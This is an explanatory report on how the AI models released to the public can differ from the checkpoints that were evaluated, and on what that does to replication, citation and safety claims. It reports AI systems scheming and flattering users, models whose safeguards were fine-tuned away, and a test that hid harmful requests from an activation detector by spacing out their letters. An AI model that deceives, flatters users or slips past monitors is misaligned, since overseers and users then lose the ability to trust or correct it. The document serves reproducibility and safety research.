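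Published checks are biased in the other direction, because a researcher is more likely to have something to write about after finding a mismatch than after finding a match. Shen and Li found that 71 of 72 MU-Bench checkpoints reproduced, but they checked only because they had to before they could study something else. Dividing the known mismatches by the known checks would therefore probably give too high a rate. Disclosures are also biased, since authors can report a mismatch only if they kept good enough records to notice it. Pan could identify the public ConvMemory model as a later export because its manifest recorded the recipe and the source experiment, so the known cases are likely to include some unusually careful authors.

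## What do mismatches do to replication and citation?

Someone who doesn't notice a mismatch may repeat a paper's test on the public model, get a different number and conclude that a sound result is false. An imprecise citation can also credit a paper's results to weights the paper did not evaluate.

### Why a failed replication is hard to interpret

Suppose an outside researcher repeats the Heron-Med test and finds 8% misaligned answers where the paper reported 20%, with enough answers to rule out chance. The original claim may be wrong, perhaps because of a bug in the team's scoring script. The researcher's procedure may differ from the team's, for example in the chat template. Or the researcher may have loaded a different model, such as the retrained weights the team uploaded in June. The researcher can't tell from the 8% alone which of these produced it. EleutherAI's failed rerun of the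 insecure-code experiment is hard to interpret for much the same reason.

If a paper gives the full commit hash of the evaluated weights and a researcher replicating the work loads that commit, both have used the same files. This rules out a different model as the reason for a failed replication, leaving only the claim and the procedure in dispute. The hash has to come from the paper, because pinning whatever revision is current makes the new result repeatable but doesn't show that it came from the model in the paper.

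Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Say a reader thinks the paper's claim has a 30% chance of being false. A false claim fails to replicate 95% of the time. A true claim fails 10% of the time with the right model and 70% of the time with the wrong one. If the replication used the right model and failed, the chance that the claim is false rises to

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10) = 80%

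If there is a one in four chance that the researcher had the wrong model, attempts to replicate a true claim fail 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 25% of the time. A failed replication then raises the chance that the claim is false to only 62%.

Even when a replication pins its models, much of its procedure can still be open to dispute. In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) tried to reproduce a finding by Zhao about when to trust a model's step-by-step reasoning. Zhao cut the reasoning off after each step, sampled five short continuations and measured how much their answers disagreed. The model was right more often when the disagreement never rose from one step to the next. Cochran preregistered the hypotheses and success criteria, then ran four open models at pinned revisions on two complete sets of mathematics problems. Both studies used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as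 the main model.

| Result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Zhao | Cochran |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, overall accuracy | About 89.5% | 84.6% |
| GSM8K, advantage when disagreement never rises | 11.5 points | 9.6 points |
| MATH-500, overall accuracy | 39.4% | 50.5% |
| MATH-500, advantage when disagreement never rises | 33.3 points | 27.5 points |

The finding replicated, but the model's overall accuracy was about 5 points lower on one test and 11 points higher on the other. Cochran lists seven differences in procedure that could explain these gaps, though someone who saw only the accuracies might suspect different weights. For example, Cochran sampled the main chain of reasoning at temperature 0.7 and Zhao at 0.1. On MATH-500, Zhao's documented rule looks for a number at the end of the answer, while Cochran's takes the last boxed expression, which may explain much of the 11-point gap. Cochran could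 not check this because Zhao published neither the code nor the wording of the system prompt. The comparison of the two procedures doesn't list a revision for Zhao's model either, so it matches the two models only by name.

Differences like these make a successful replication more convincing and a failed one less so. The finding held despite seven changes, so it probably doesn't depend on the details of Zhao's set-up. If the replication had failed, any of those changes or the weights could have been the cause.

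Zhao had also reported that the total fall in disagreement doesn't predict whether an answer is correct. Cochran found no correlation on GSM8K (−0.018) but a clear one on MATH-500 (0.414). Zhao had measured this only on 300 GSM8K problems, so the two results are consistent, but Cochran's suggests that Zhao's claim is narrower than it sounded. Cochran's higher temperature could also have affected this measure.

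### Why closed models lose their versions

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) start from an assumption behind most experiments on language models. A result tells us about a model's future behavior only if the model's name still refers to the same system. They argue that this often fails for closed models, which users can reach only through a chat page or a programming interface:

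- The provider may update a model without announcing it.
- The default version behind a name such as GPT-4o can change.
- A new version may behave very differently. When researchers compared the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognizing prime numbers, scores differed by as much as 60%.
- The provider can change the hidden system prompt, the filters or the memory of past chats while the model itself stays the same.
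- The provider eventually retires old versions, including both versions of GPT-3.5 from the prime-number test.

A provider could largely solve the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving credible assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does all this. Dated versions help users choose an exact version, but replicators can't use them after the provider shuts them down.

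Model retirement already affects much of the literature. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used an AI model to list every model in 74,029 papers on language processing. When they checked a sample by hand, the list was 94.6% accurate. By June 2026, 71.6% of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had used at least one version that its provider had since deprecated (marked for retirement). About a third had used one that was already shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from those companies had been shut down. Dong and colleagues also cite Angermeir and colleagues, who tried to reproduce 85 studies that relied on OpenAI models. None was fully reproducible, and retired versions were one of several reasons.

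With open weights, a researcher can download a version of a model and run it for as long as they have the files. Michaelov and colleagues note that open weights allow stable versions but don't guarantee them, because the owner can still update or remove the model. They advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded the model and, if the license allows, to keep a copy they can share.

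They also suggest that researchers without the necessary hardware use a company that hosts open-weight models, and say that this solves the versioning problem. This is too optimistic, because hosts can retire models too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that on August 17, 2026, ten of the 15 models named in the study no longer answered queries. One was gemma3:12b, an open-weight model retired in July. Anyone who had downloaded its weights could still run it, but researchers who relied on the hosted copy could no longer query it.

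The checklist that Michaelov and colleagues propose asks for at least a link and a date of access or download for open-weight models. A date is often enough to find the right commit. If a researcher downloaded Heron-Med on March 20, the history shows that the latest commit at the time was from March 3. But the date can point to the wrong commit if the script loaded an older copy from the computer's cache, and it helps little if the owner has erased the history. A full commit hash prevents the first problem but not the second.

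Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some research: showing that a system can do something at all, producing solutions that others can check, and studying the products people actually use. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in a recorded test, the test is still evidence of that after the company retires the model, but it can't show how often the replacement does the same.

### Citing a paper for the wrong weights

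Researchers usually cite a model by citing its paper, but developers keep releasing new versions after the paper appears. Cochran used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and cited the Mistral 7B report, warning that it covers only the base model and version 0.1 of the instruct model. Version 0.3 has no paper of its own. Without the warning, readers could assume that the scores and training details in the report describe the weights Cochran ran.

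*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) similarly cites the May 2025 Qwen3 report for two models whose names include "2507", meaning July 2025. The citation does little harm here because the paper also gives each model's commit hash.

Often there is no better paper to cite. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reports that, of 171 language-model architectures in Hugging Face's Transformers library, 80 have documentation that links to no preprint. The other 91 link to 82 different papers, so some architectures share a paper, sometimes correctly, since one paper can introduce two architectures. A single architecture can also cover many released models, so the number of models without a paper of their own is probably much larger than these figures suggest.

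Papers also have versions, so someone who cites "the TAR paper" for how long the safeguard lasts could mean hundreds or thousands of fine-tuning steps, depending on the version.

Citing the repository instead of the paper solves only part of the problem, because a repository's name covers every version its owner has uploaded. Adding the commit hash identifies the version, so readers can connect results from separate researchers. Cochran used commit 916b56a4 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as did Saukkoriipi's team in their Finnish study. The model had the lowest accuracy of Cochran's four models on GSM8K, at 34.0%, and of the 14 models in the Finnish study, at 50.4%. Readers can treat these as results for the same weights without checking whether DeepSeek changed the files between the studies.

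A quantized copy needs two hashes, one for its own file and one for the weights it came from. *The Entanglement Wall* gives only the file's own hash for its four-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 32B. One of its experiments tested whether disguising a harmful request could hide it from a detector that reads the model's internal activity. Putting spaces between the letters hid 50 of 135 requests with the 16-bit model and 51 of 138 with the four-bit copy. Adding an underscore after each letter hid 45 of 135 and 41 of 138, respectively.

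The two models behaved similarly. The small gap on the underscore test, 33% against 30%, could come from quantization, a different revision, or the separate software and detector used with the four-bit copy.

### How many papers state an exact version?

Researchers in three fields have counted how often papers identify the version of a model. They used different definitions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

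| Field | What they counted | Share with a version | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing (Dong and colleagues) | 56,359 mentions of closed models | 14.0% | An exact snapshot |
| Software engineering (Korn and colleagues) | 286 conference papers | 16.4% | A specific snapshot or date |
| Medicine (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | PubMed records that name a model | 67.8% | A version, access date, sampling setting or similar detail |
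| Medicine, randomized trials only | 58 records | 50.0% | The same |

The software engineering figure comes from *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers read papers from the field's three leading conferences since 2022. Although 92% of the papers named the model and 70% gave at least one setting, most often the temperature, only 47 papers gave an exact version. The researchers did not count a label such as "gpt-3.5" as an exact version, because it covers several quite different models.

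Medicine's higher figure is partly due to a looser test. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) accepted a sampling setting as enough to identify the system, though a temperature of 0 could describe any model. But the paper seems to have relied on titles and abstracts, so it may have missed versions given only in the full text. The share that identified the system rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026, which is a real improvement unless abstracts just became more detailed. Randomized trials did worse than any other kind of experiment, although doctors and regulators give them the most weight.

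These figures don't show how often papers give a commit hash for open weights. Dong and colleagues report that 19% of mentions of open-weight models don't even state the model's size.

Reporting guidelines already ask for more:

- In software engineering, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) says that authors must give the exact version, the configuration and the date of the study in the paper itself. They should also report any quantization, and share fine-tuned weights or explain why they can't.
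- In security research, *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists "Model Ambiguity" as a common pitfall and calls for an exact snapshot, such as an endpoint version, a commit ID or an access date.
- In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues name four guidelines that require authors to identify the model. One of them, CONSORT-AI, asks for the algorithm's version in reports of clinical trials.

The software engineering guidelines appeared too late to influence the papers that Korn and colleagues read. In medicine, though, half of the trials fell short despite the guidelines. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think journals could fix this by enforcing the guidelines at submission. That would probably work for missing versions, which an editor can easily spot, but an editor can't tell whether the stated version is the one that produced the results.

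Some of the advice is also not specific enough for open weights. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the exact variant, the number of parameters and any quantization, but all three commits of Heron-Med would fit the same description, even though one has retrained weights.

### What a model citation should contain

Saukkoriipi and colleagues set a good example by listing the repository and commit hash of all 16 models they considered. They tested whether open models could answer questions about the records of 183 Finnish patients, most of whom had been treated or screened for breast cancer. Five entries from their supplementary table appear below, with the accuracy each model reached at three levels of precision.

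| Repository | Commit hash | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| google/gemma-3-4b-it | 093f9f388b31de276ce2de164bdc2081324b9767 | 72.6% | 71.8% | 66.9% |
| deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 916b56a44061fd5cd7d6a8fb632557ed4f724f60 | 50.4% | 49.8% | 46.3% |
| meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0e9e39f249a16976918f6564b8830bc894c89659 | 79.9% | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| meta-llama/Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 1605565b47bb9346c5515c34102e054115b4f98b | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% |
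| Qwen/Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | cdbee75f17c01a7cc42f958dc650907174af0554 | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.3% |

Outsiders can't repeat the whole study because the patient records are private, but they can load exactly the same models. Citing the hash without the precision isn't enough, though, because the same files could give accuracies 30 points apart. The 70B Llama model drops by that much at 8 bits, although all three of its scores come from one commit. Since 8-bit weights normally lose less detail than 4-bit ones, the cause is probably something about the 8-bit method rather than rounding alone.

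A full citation of Heron-Med would have six parts:

| Part | Entry for Heron-Med |
|---|---|
| Paper and its version | The Heron-Med preprint, version 1 |
| Repository | The full name on Hugging Face, including the account |
| Commit hash | All 40 characters, beginning 7c41e0b |
| Date of access | March 20 |
| Settings | 16-bit weights, the base model's chat template, no system prompt, temperature 1.0, at most 2,048 tokens per answer |
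| Relation to the evaluated model | Same weights. The authors state that this commit produced the 20% |

This is too long for a sentence in the main text, but it fits in one row of an appendix table, even in a paper that tests many models. For a closed model, the provider's dated version replaces the commit hash, and the date of the test matters more. Authors should also name the service they used. Dong and colleagues warn that the same model can differ in version and default settings between its developer's interface, a cloud company's and a reseller's.

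The last part of the citation is the hardest for readers to work out themselves. For the June weights, it would read "retrained after publication, so the paper's 20% does not apply." For a rerun, it would include the seed if the authors gave one. If the authors never said how the public weights relate to the ones they tested, the entry should be "not stated", because later papers may repeat a guess as fact.

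## When does a safety claim carry over to the released model?

From a good citation, readers can learn how the public model is related to the evaluated one. Anyone who plans to use the model, or has to decide whether to release it, also needs to know whether the evaluated model's safety results apply to it. People usually answer with an argument of this form:

1. Model A behaved safely under set-up S.
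2. Model B is related to A in way R.
3. Therefore B is safe in use.

The argument can fail in three ways. A may have unsafe behavior that the test was too small to reveal, people may use B under conditions unlike S, and B may behave differently from A. Identical files for A and B rule out only the third.

### Averages, rare failures and upper bounds

Whether the argument works depends a great deal on what "safely" means in its first line.

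Some safety claims are about average behavior, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Averages are fairly stable under small changes to a model, because a change that makes some answers worse often makes others better. For example, two runs of the same Qwen3-8B safety training gave unsafe answers at similar rates. The misalignment rates of the insecure-code models were much less stable. When an average does shift, a moderately large retest of the released model will usually detect it.

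Other claims are about the absence of a rare failure. Suppose the Heron-Med team trains a second model, Heron-Safe, to refuse to help with poisoning, and it refuses all 300 test requests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the team can say with 95% confidence that Heron-Safe fails on less than about 1% of such requests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. If users make 100,000 similar requests, the test result is still compatible with almost 1,000 harmful answers. The calculation also treats the test requests as a random sample of the ones users will make, and someone who is trying to break the model won't choose requests at random.

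All 300 answers came from Heron-Safe, so the 1% bound on the failure rate applies only to that model. If the team releases a retrained version, it can reuse the bound only by assuming a limit on how much the failure rate has risen. Allowing for one extra percentage point would raise the bound to 2%, but the 300 trials provide no evidence that one point is enough.

Claims about rare failures carry over worst, mainly because a change too small to notice in an average can make rare failures much more common. A change of one percentage point hardly matters if a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, but adding one point to a failure rate of 0.1% makes failures eleven times as common. Repeating the test may not reveal the problem. If retraining raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the new model would still have a 22% chance of showing no failures in 300 trials.

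Chang and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that work differ between pretraining runs. If the released model comes from a different run than the evaluated model, a list of jailbreaks that the evaluated model resists is weak evidence about the released one.

A safety claim can also set an upper bound on capability, for instance that a model can't give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. To support it, testers have to try hard to get the model's best performance, because a low score may only reflect refusals or a poor set-up. The claim then carries over only to less capable models. Anthropic reasoned this way in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the report's section on AI that automates research and development. That section's argument covers catastrophic risk from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model."

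This argument makes sense for harms that require great ability, but it is less convincing for bad inclinations, since a weaker model with poor safety training may be more likely to deceive people than a stronger one.

### How the two models are related

The table is a rough guide to what A's results support and what someone should add before relying on B.

| Relation of B to A | What usually carries over | Evidence to add |
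|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Every result, for the tested set-up | Tests with the system prompt, tools and settings that people will use |
| A after late safety training | Upper bounds on capability, if the training taught no new skills | The tests that found faults in A, and others that the training did not target |
| Rerun | Average behavior, within the spread between runs | Results from several runs, or a retest of the released one |
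| Revised variant | Findings about the method | All the original tests, including those unrelated to the corrected fault |
| Quantized copy | Upper bounds on capability | A comparison with the full-precision weights under the same settings |
| Further fine-tuned copy | Very little | New safety tests, and capability tests if the new data could have taught something dangerous |

Even identical weights may need new tests if the developer evaluated them with protections that users can remove. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can easily switch off the filters around it. If a filter was all that stopped a dangerous answer during the test, the result applies to a service that keeps the filter but not to the downloadable weights.

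Late safety training is supposed to make B safer than A, so A's results are often a reasonable worst case for the faults that the training targeted. But the released Claude Opus 4 schemed about as often as the early snapshot under Apollo's strongest prompts, so safety did not improve under every condition. A's results are also a poor worst case if the developer was improving the model's abilities at the same time.

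The argument is weakest for fine-tuned copies. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on even harmless data brought out harmful behavior, and they report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. A developer can't test every copy that other people will make, but it can estimate the worst that such a copy could do.

### Testing a more dangerous model on purpose

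Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it tested variants that it never intended to release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that testing only the released version has a serious flaw, because a determined attacker can fine-tune the refusals away. They therefore trained private variants of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

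On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a private variant scored above the human expert baseline. The zero accurately measured the released model's behavior, but it would have been useless as an upper bound on what someone could do with the weights.

OpenAI reverses the usual argument by testing a variant that its staff made as dangerous as they could. If that variant still falls short of some threshold, the public weights should too, and so should copies that attackers make with similar effort. Testing this variant therefore gives better evidence than testing the released model.

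OpenAI set the threshold at its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It had rated its closed model o3 below that level in both biology and cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own tests, the biology variant beat o3 by one point on one evaluation and did worse on the rest, and none of the gpt-oss versions beat o3 at cybersecurity. Of the open-weight models compared, the biology variant was generally the most capable, though often by a small margin.

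In additional tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the variants performed about as well as o3 on average, so the margin in biology is not large. The bound therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's full potential, because their training data was limited and their software tools were simple. The study is best read as a worst-case estimate for 2025 methods. Attackers will get better methods, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights when they do. On the other hand, the team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss added.

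The study also has a version mismatch. The team evaluated a near-final checkpoint, while the gpt-oss model card reports results for the release version, and according to a footnote the numbers are "not exactly comparable." Anyone who wants the public model's exact refusal rate has to use the release version. The mismatch matters less for an upper bound on dangerous abilities, because the last stage of ordinary training is unlikely to have raised them as much as training designed to do so. Wallace and colleagues describe the two checkpoints' capabilities as similar.

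### What the rules require when a model changes

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers advanced models that could cause large-scale harm.

Under the chapter's glossary, one model can have many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment generally has to cover the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A company therefore can't meet the standard by testing only a version that refuses all dangerous requests.

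The company also has to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable, states when that explanation would no longer hold, and compares test scores across versions. The company must update the report after a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to. Examples in the Code of Practice include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. If the company made the change deliberately and plans to put the changed model on the market, it has to complete a full risk assessment first, though it can reuse earlier parts that still apply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's risk management much more demanding than current industry practice.

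The Code also sets conditions for a form of the transfer argument. A company can treat model B as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model A if:

- it foresees no materially different way for B to cause the harm in question;
- B scores no higher than A on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk;
- it knows of no difference between the models that could materially raise the risk.

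If B qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. The conditions work fairly well for upper bounds on capability, especially since the company must also leave a wide margin for error, but poorly for rare failures. Lightweight benchmarks mostly measure averages, and a company won't find a difference it doesn't test for. The two TAR checkpoints, for example, had nearly the same MMLU scores.

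The reference model may also not have had the full assessment. A company can use a model without one as a reference if the model was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

California leaves more to developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

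The law doesn't define "substantially modified." Large developers have to publish safety frameworks that describe, among other things, how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report, so each company decides whether its own changes count. METR's public-domain template for these frameworks has separate headings for "Safely derived models" and "Reassessment for material changes". It is better to settle both before a launch date puts pressure on the decision.

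Under the California law, giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a company can have an early snapshot tested without publishing a report on it. However, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company could well break this rule if it knowingly presented a safer version's results as the released model's, though probably not if it did so by honest mistake.

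Somebody would first have to notice the false statement. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) view the law more favorably. They describe it as a division of labor in which companies design their safety practices and disclose evidence, and the government verifies that evidence. They add that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. But they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that capacity, the state would have to rely on a company's own account of which version it tested.

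### Government and outside testers in 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, gave US agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access to advanced models. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", which depends on classified tests of its hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

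The order doesn't require developers to release the same version that the government tests. The framework might add such a requirement, but outsiders can't check. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had announced the finished framework on August 3 without disclosing the document, the metrics or the start date. The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

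The secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The article proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centers.

The released model is likely to differ from the tested one if developers keep training while the government tests. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, or about 28 calendar days. An evaluation of that length would leave two of the 30 days to correct any faults and no time to test the corrected model. Automated benchmarks may take much less time, and could then be rerun on the final weights.

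Britain may have no government test results to carry over to a released model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models.

Outside assessors have also begun to work with models that companies use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The assessment covered a fixed period, February 16 to March 16, 2026, rather than a particular release. This suited its aim of assessing the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Someone using a model released in April would still need to know whether METR had tested that model, or at least a more capable one.

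Some of this work is about protections that aren't in the weights. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems Anthropic uses for its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Changing a monitor can make a safety claim out of date even if the model stays the same.

Close access has an advantage over a single test before release, because assessors who stay in contact with a developer can ask which checkpoint produced a result and repeat the test on the next one. But they have to actually do this, since access alone doesn't establish which version a result applies to.

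### Does every change need new tests?

Developers often have good reason to regard most small model updates as harmless. The retrained Pythia models matched the old ones on benchmarks, and nearly all the PolyPythias reruns did about as well as the originals. Full testing is also slow. If a company updated a model every two weeks and spent 20 business days testing each update, it would always have two rounds of tests in progress, and users would wait four weeks for every correction, including those that make the model safer.

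However, most of the evidence for this view concerns average scores, and some updates have turned out badly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the then widely used GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues recount that outside evaluations found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to the previous version. The effects of the changes described in earlier sections can be just as hard to judge in advance. One Qwen3 model became significantly misaligned within a few training steps, and storing a Llama model in 8 bits lowered its score by 30 points on questions about medical records.

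The evidence supports testing again after every change, but which test is needed depends on the change. If a developer only converts the file format, comparing the weights and a few outputs is enough. A new system prompt or chat template calls for repeating the safety tests under the new settings. New weights need new automated tests, with enough trials to detect rare failures. In the Heron-Safe example, 3,000 answers with no failures from the retrained model would put its failure rate below about 0.1%. Changes that could add dangerous abilities, such as new tools or extensive further training, justify the full assessment.

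The EU similarly combines lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life with a full assessment for material changes. But a company may not recognize a material change without testing. OpenAI presumably did not expect its GPT-4o update to encourage self-harm. The lighter tests should therefore cover every update that reaches users, including those the developer considers trivial.

Open-weight models deserve more testing before release because developers can't undo the release. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone who used it through the company's services, but it can't replace the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have downloaded. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

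## How can anyone check which model was evaluated?

Anyone deciding which tests a released model needs must first know whether it differs from the evaluated one. Authors sometimes don't say whether it does, or get it wrong. The checks an outsider can run depend on access. Some require both models' files, while others require only the public weights and the answers reported in the paper. The weakest checks can be run even on a hosted service that returns only text.

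### Comparing the files

Anyone with two files can compare their SHA-256 hashes, and a match means the files are identical. Authors who can't release the evaluated checkpoint can still publish its hash so that readers can compare it with the hash of a later release.

When the hashes differ, the weights may still be the same, because somebody may have saved them in another format. Suppose the owner of a tiny model converts its three weights from the 16-bit BF16 format to 32 bits. Each pair of characters below is one byte.

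| Value of the weight | Bytes in the 16-bit file | Bytes in the 32-bit file |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3F 00 | 3F 00 00 00 |
| −1.25 | BF A0 | BF A0 00 00 |
| 0.030029296875 | 3C F6 | 3C F6 00 00 |

The conversion only adds zeros, so every value stays the same. But one file now holds 6 bytes and the other 12, so their hashes differ. Real weight files also contain the name and shape of each tensor (an array of weights), so renaming a tensor changes the hash too.

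Converting weights from 32 bits to 16 can change their values. A 32-bit weight of 0.03 has the bytes 3C F5 C2 8F. The nearest BF16 value is about 0.03003, which has the bytes 3C F6.

If the hashes differ, a short script can compare the tensors directly. It can load both models, match the tensors by name and shape, and subtract one set from the other. If every difference is zero, the weights are the same. If not, and one copy is stored at higher precision, the script can round that copy to the other's format and compare again. An exact match then means that rounding explains the whole difference.

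Small weight differences that rounding doesn't explain are easy to misread, especially in fine-tuned models. They are best compared with how far each model has moved from its base. For example, one training run might move a base model's weight from 0.0320 to 0.0340, and another might move it to 0.0335. The two results look nearly the same because they are within 1.5% of each other, but the gap is a quarter of the change that the first run made.

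If a conversion has split or renamed blocks of weights, the tensors no longer line up, so it is easier to compare the two models' raw output scores, as Chang and colleagues did. LoRA adapters cause a similar problem. A team may evaluate the base model with a separate adapter and then release a merged copy, made by adding the adapter's changes to the base weights and rounding the result. The merged copy is a faithful release, but its weights won't exactly match the sum the team's software used.

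Readers also have to compare the small text files that hold the tokenizer, chat template and default sampling settings.

### Scoring a paper's published answers

Most outsiders have the public weights but not the copy used in the paper. If the paper includes its prompts and answers, they can run the prompts again and compare the answers, but this is a poor test because rounding can change the answers even at temperature 0. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several hosted copies of two open models and ran the same models on their own machines. No hosted answer exactly matched the local one, though some of the hosts may also have altered the weights.

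A better check is to give the public model the published answer, one token at a time, and record the probability it assigns to each next token. The model doesn't generate any text, so an early difference can't change the rest of the answer. If the published answer was generated at temperature 0, nearly every token in it should be the model's most probable one, with exceptions only where two tokens were almost equally probable.

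For answers sampled at higher temperatures, the reader can add up the logarithms of the probabilities. The total is the log-likelihood of the answer:

ℓ(x) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the whole answer and y₁ to yₙ are its tokens. Each probability also depends on the prompt. Suppose the invented Heron-Med paper prints the answer "Put everything into gold", and a reader scores it under the evaluated weights from March and the retrained weights from June.

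| Token | Probability, March weights | Logarithm | Probability, June weights | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| everything | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| into | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| gold | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| Whole answer | 0.144 | −1.94 | 0.027 | −3.61 |

The March weights were 5.3 times as likely to produce this answer. That is weak evidence, but it accumulates quickly over many answers. Suppose a paper publishes 100 answers of 200 tokens each, and the natural log probability is higher under the March weights by an average of only 0.001 per token. The total difference is 20, which makes the March weights e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely to produce the whole set.

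This comparison only shows which candidate fits better, and the true source could be a third checkpoint that nobody uploaded. The reader also has to use the paper's chat template and temperature, because both change the probabilities. The answers have to be a complete set or a random sample, because papers on misalignment tend to print their most alarming examples, which would favor the more misaligned candidate even if it was the wrong one.

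### The model map

Log-likelihoods can also measure how similar two models are, using text that neither model generated. In *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025) computed the log-likelihood of 10,000 short passages under each of 1,018 open models, which gave each model a list of 10,000 numbers. The passages came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. The researchers then plotted the models so that those with similar lists are close together, and called the result a model map.

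The distances on the map have a precise meaning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from model A to model B is the average amount by which A's log-likelihood exceeds B's on text that A writes. Oyama and colleagues show that, if both models predict the passages well, then approximately

KL(A, B) ≈ ½ × Var(ℓ_A(x) − ℓ_B(x))

where the variance runs over the passages. If A leads B by 2, 4 and 6 on three passages, the variance is 8/3 and the estimated divergence is about 1.3. Nobody has to generate any text or compare the models pair by pair, so adding a model to the map means scoring the passages just once more.

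The table lists some of the closest neighbors of Meta's Llama 3 8B base model. The unit is bits per byte of text.

| Model | Estimated KL divergence from Meta-Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|
| Undi95/Meta-Llama-3-8B-hf | 0.00000456 |
| dfurman/Llama-3-8B-Orpo-v0.1 | 0.0104 |
| migtissera/Tess-2.0-Llama-3-8B | 0.0428 |
| nvidia/Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B | 0.191 |

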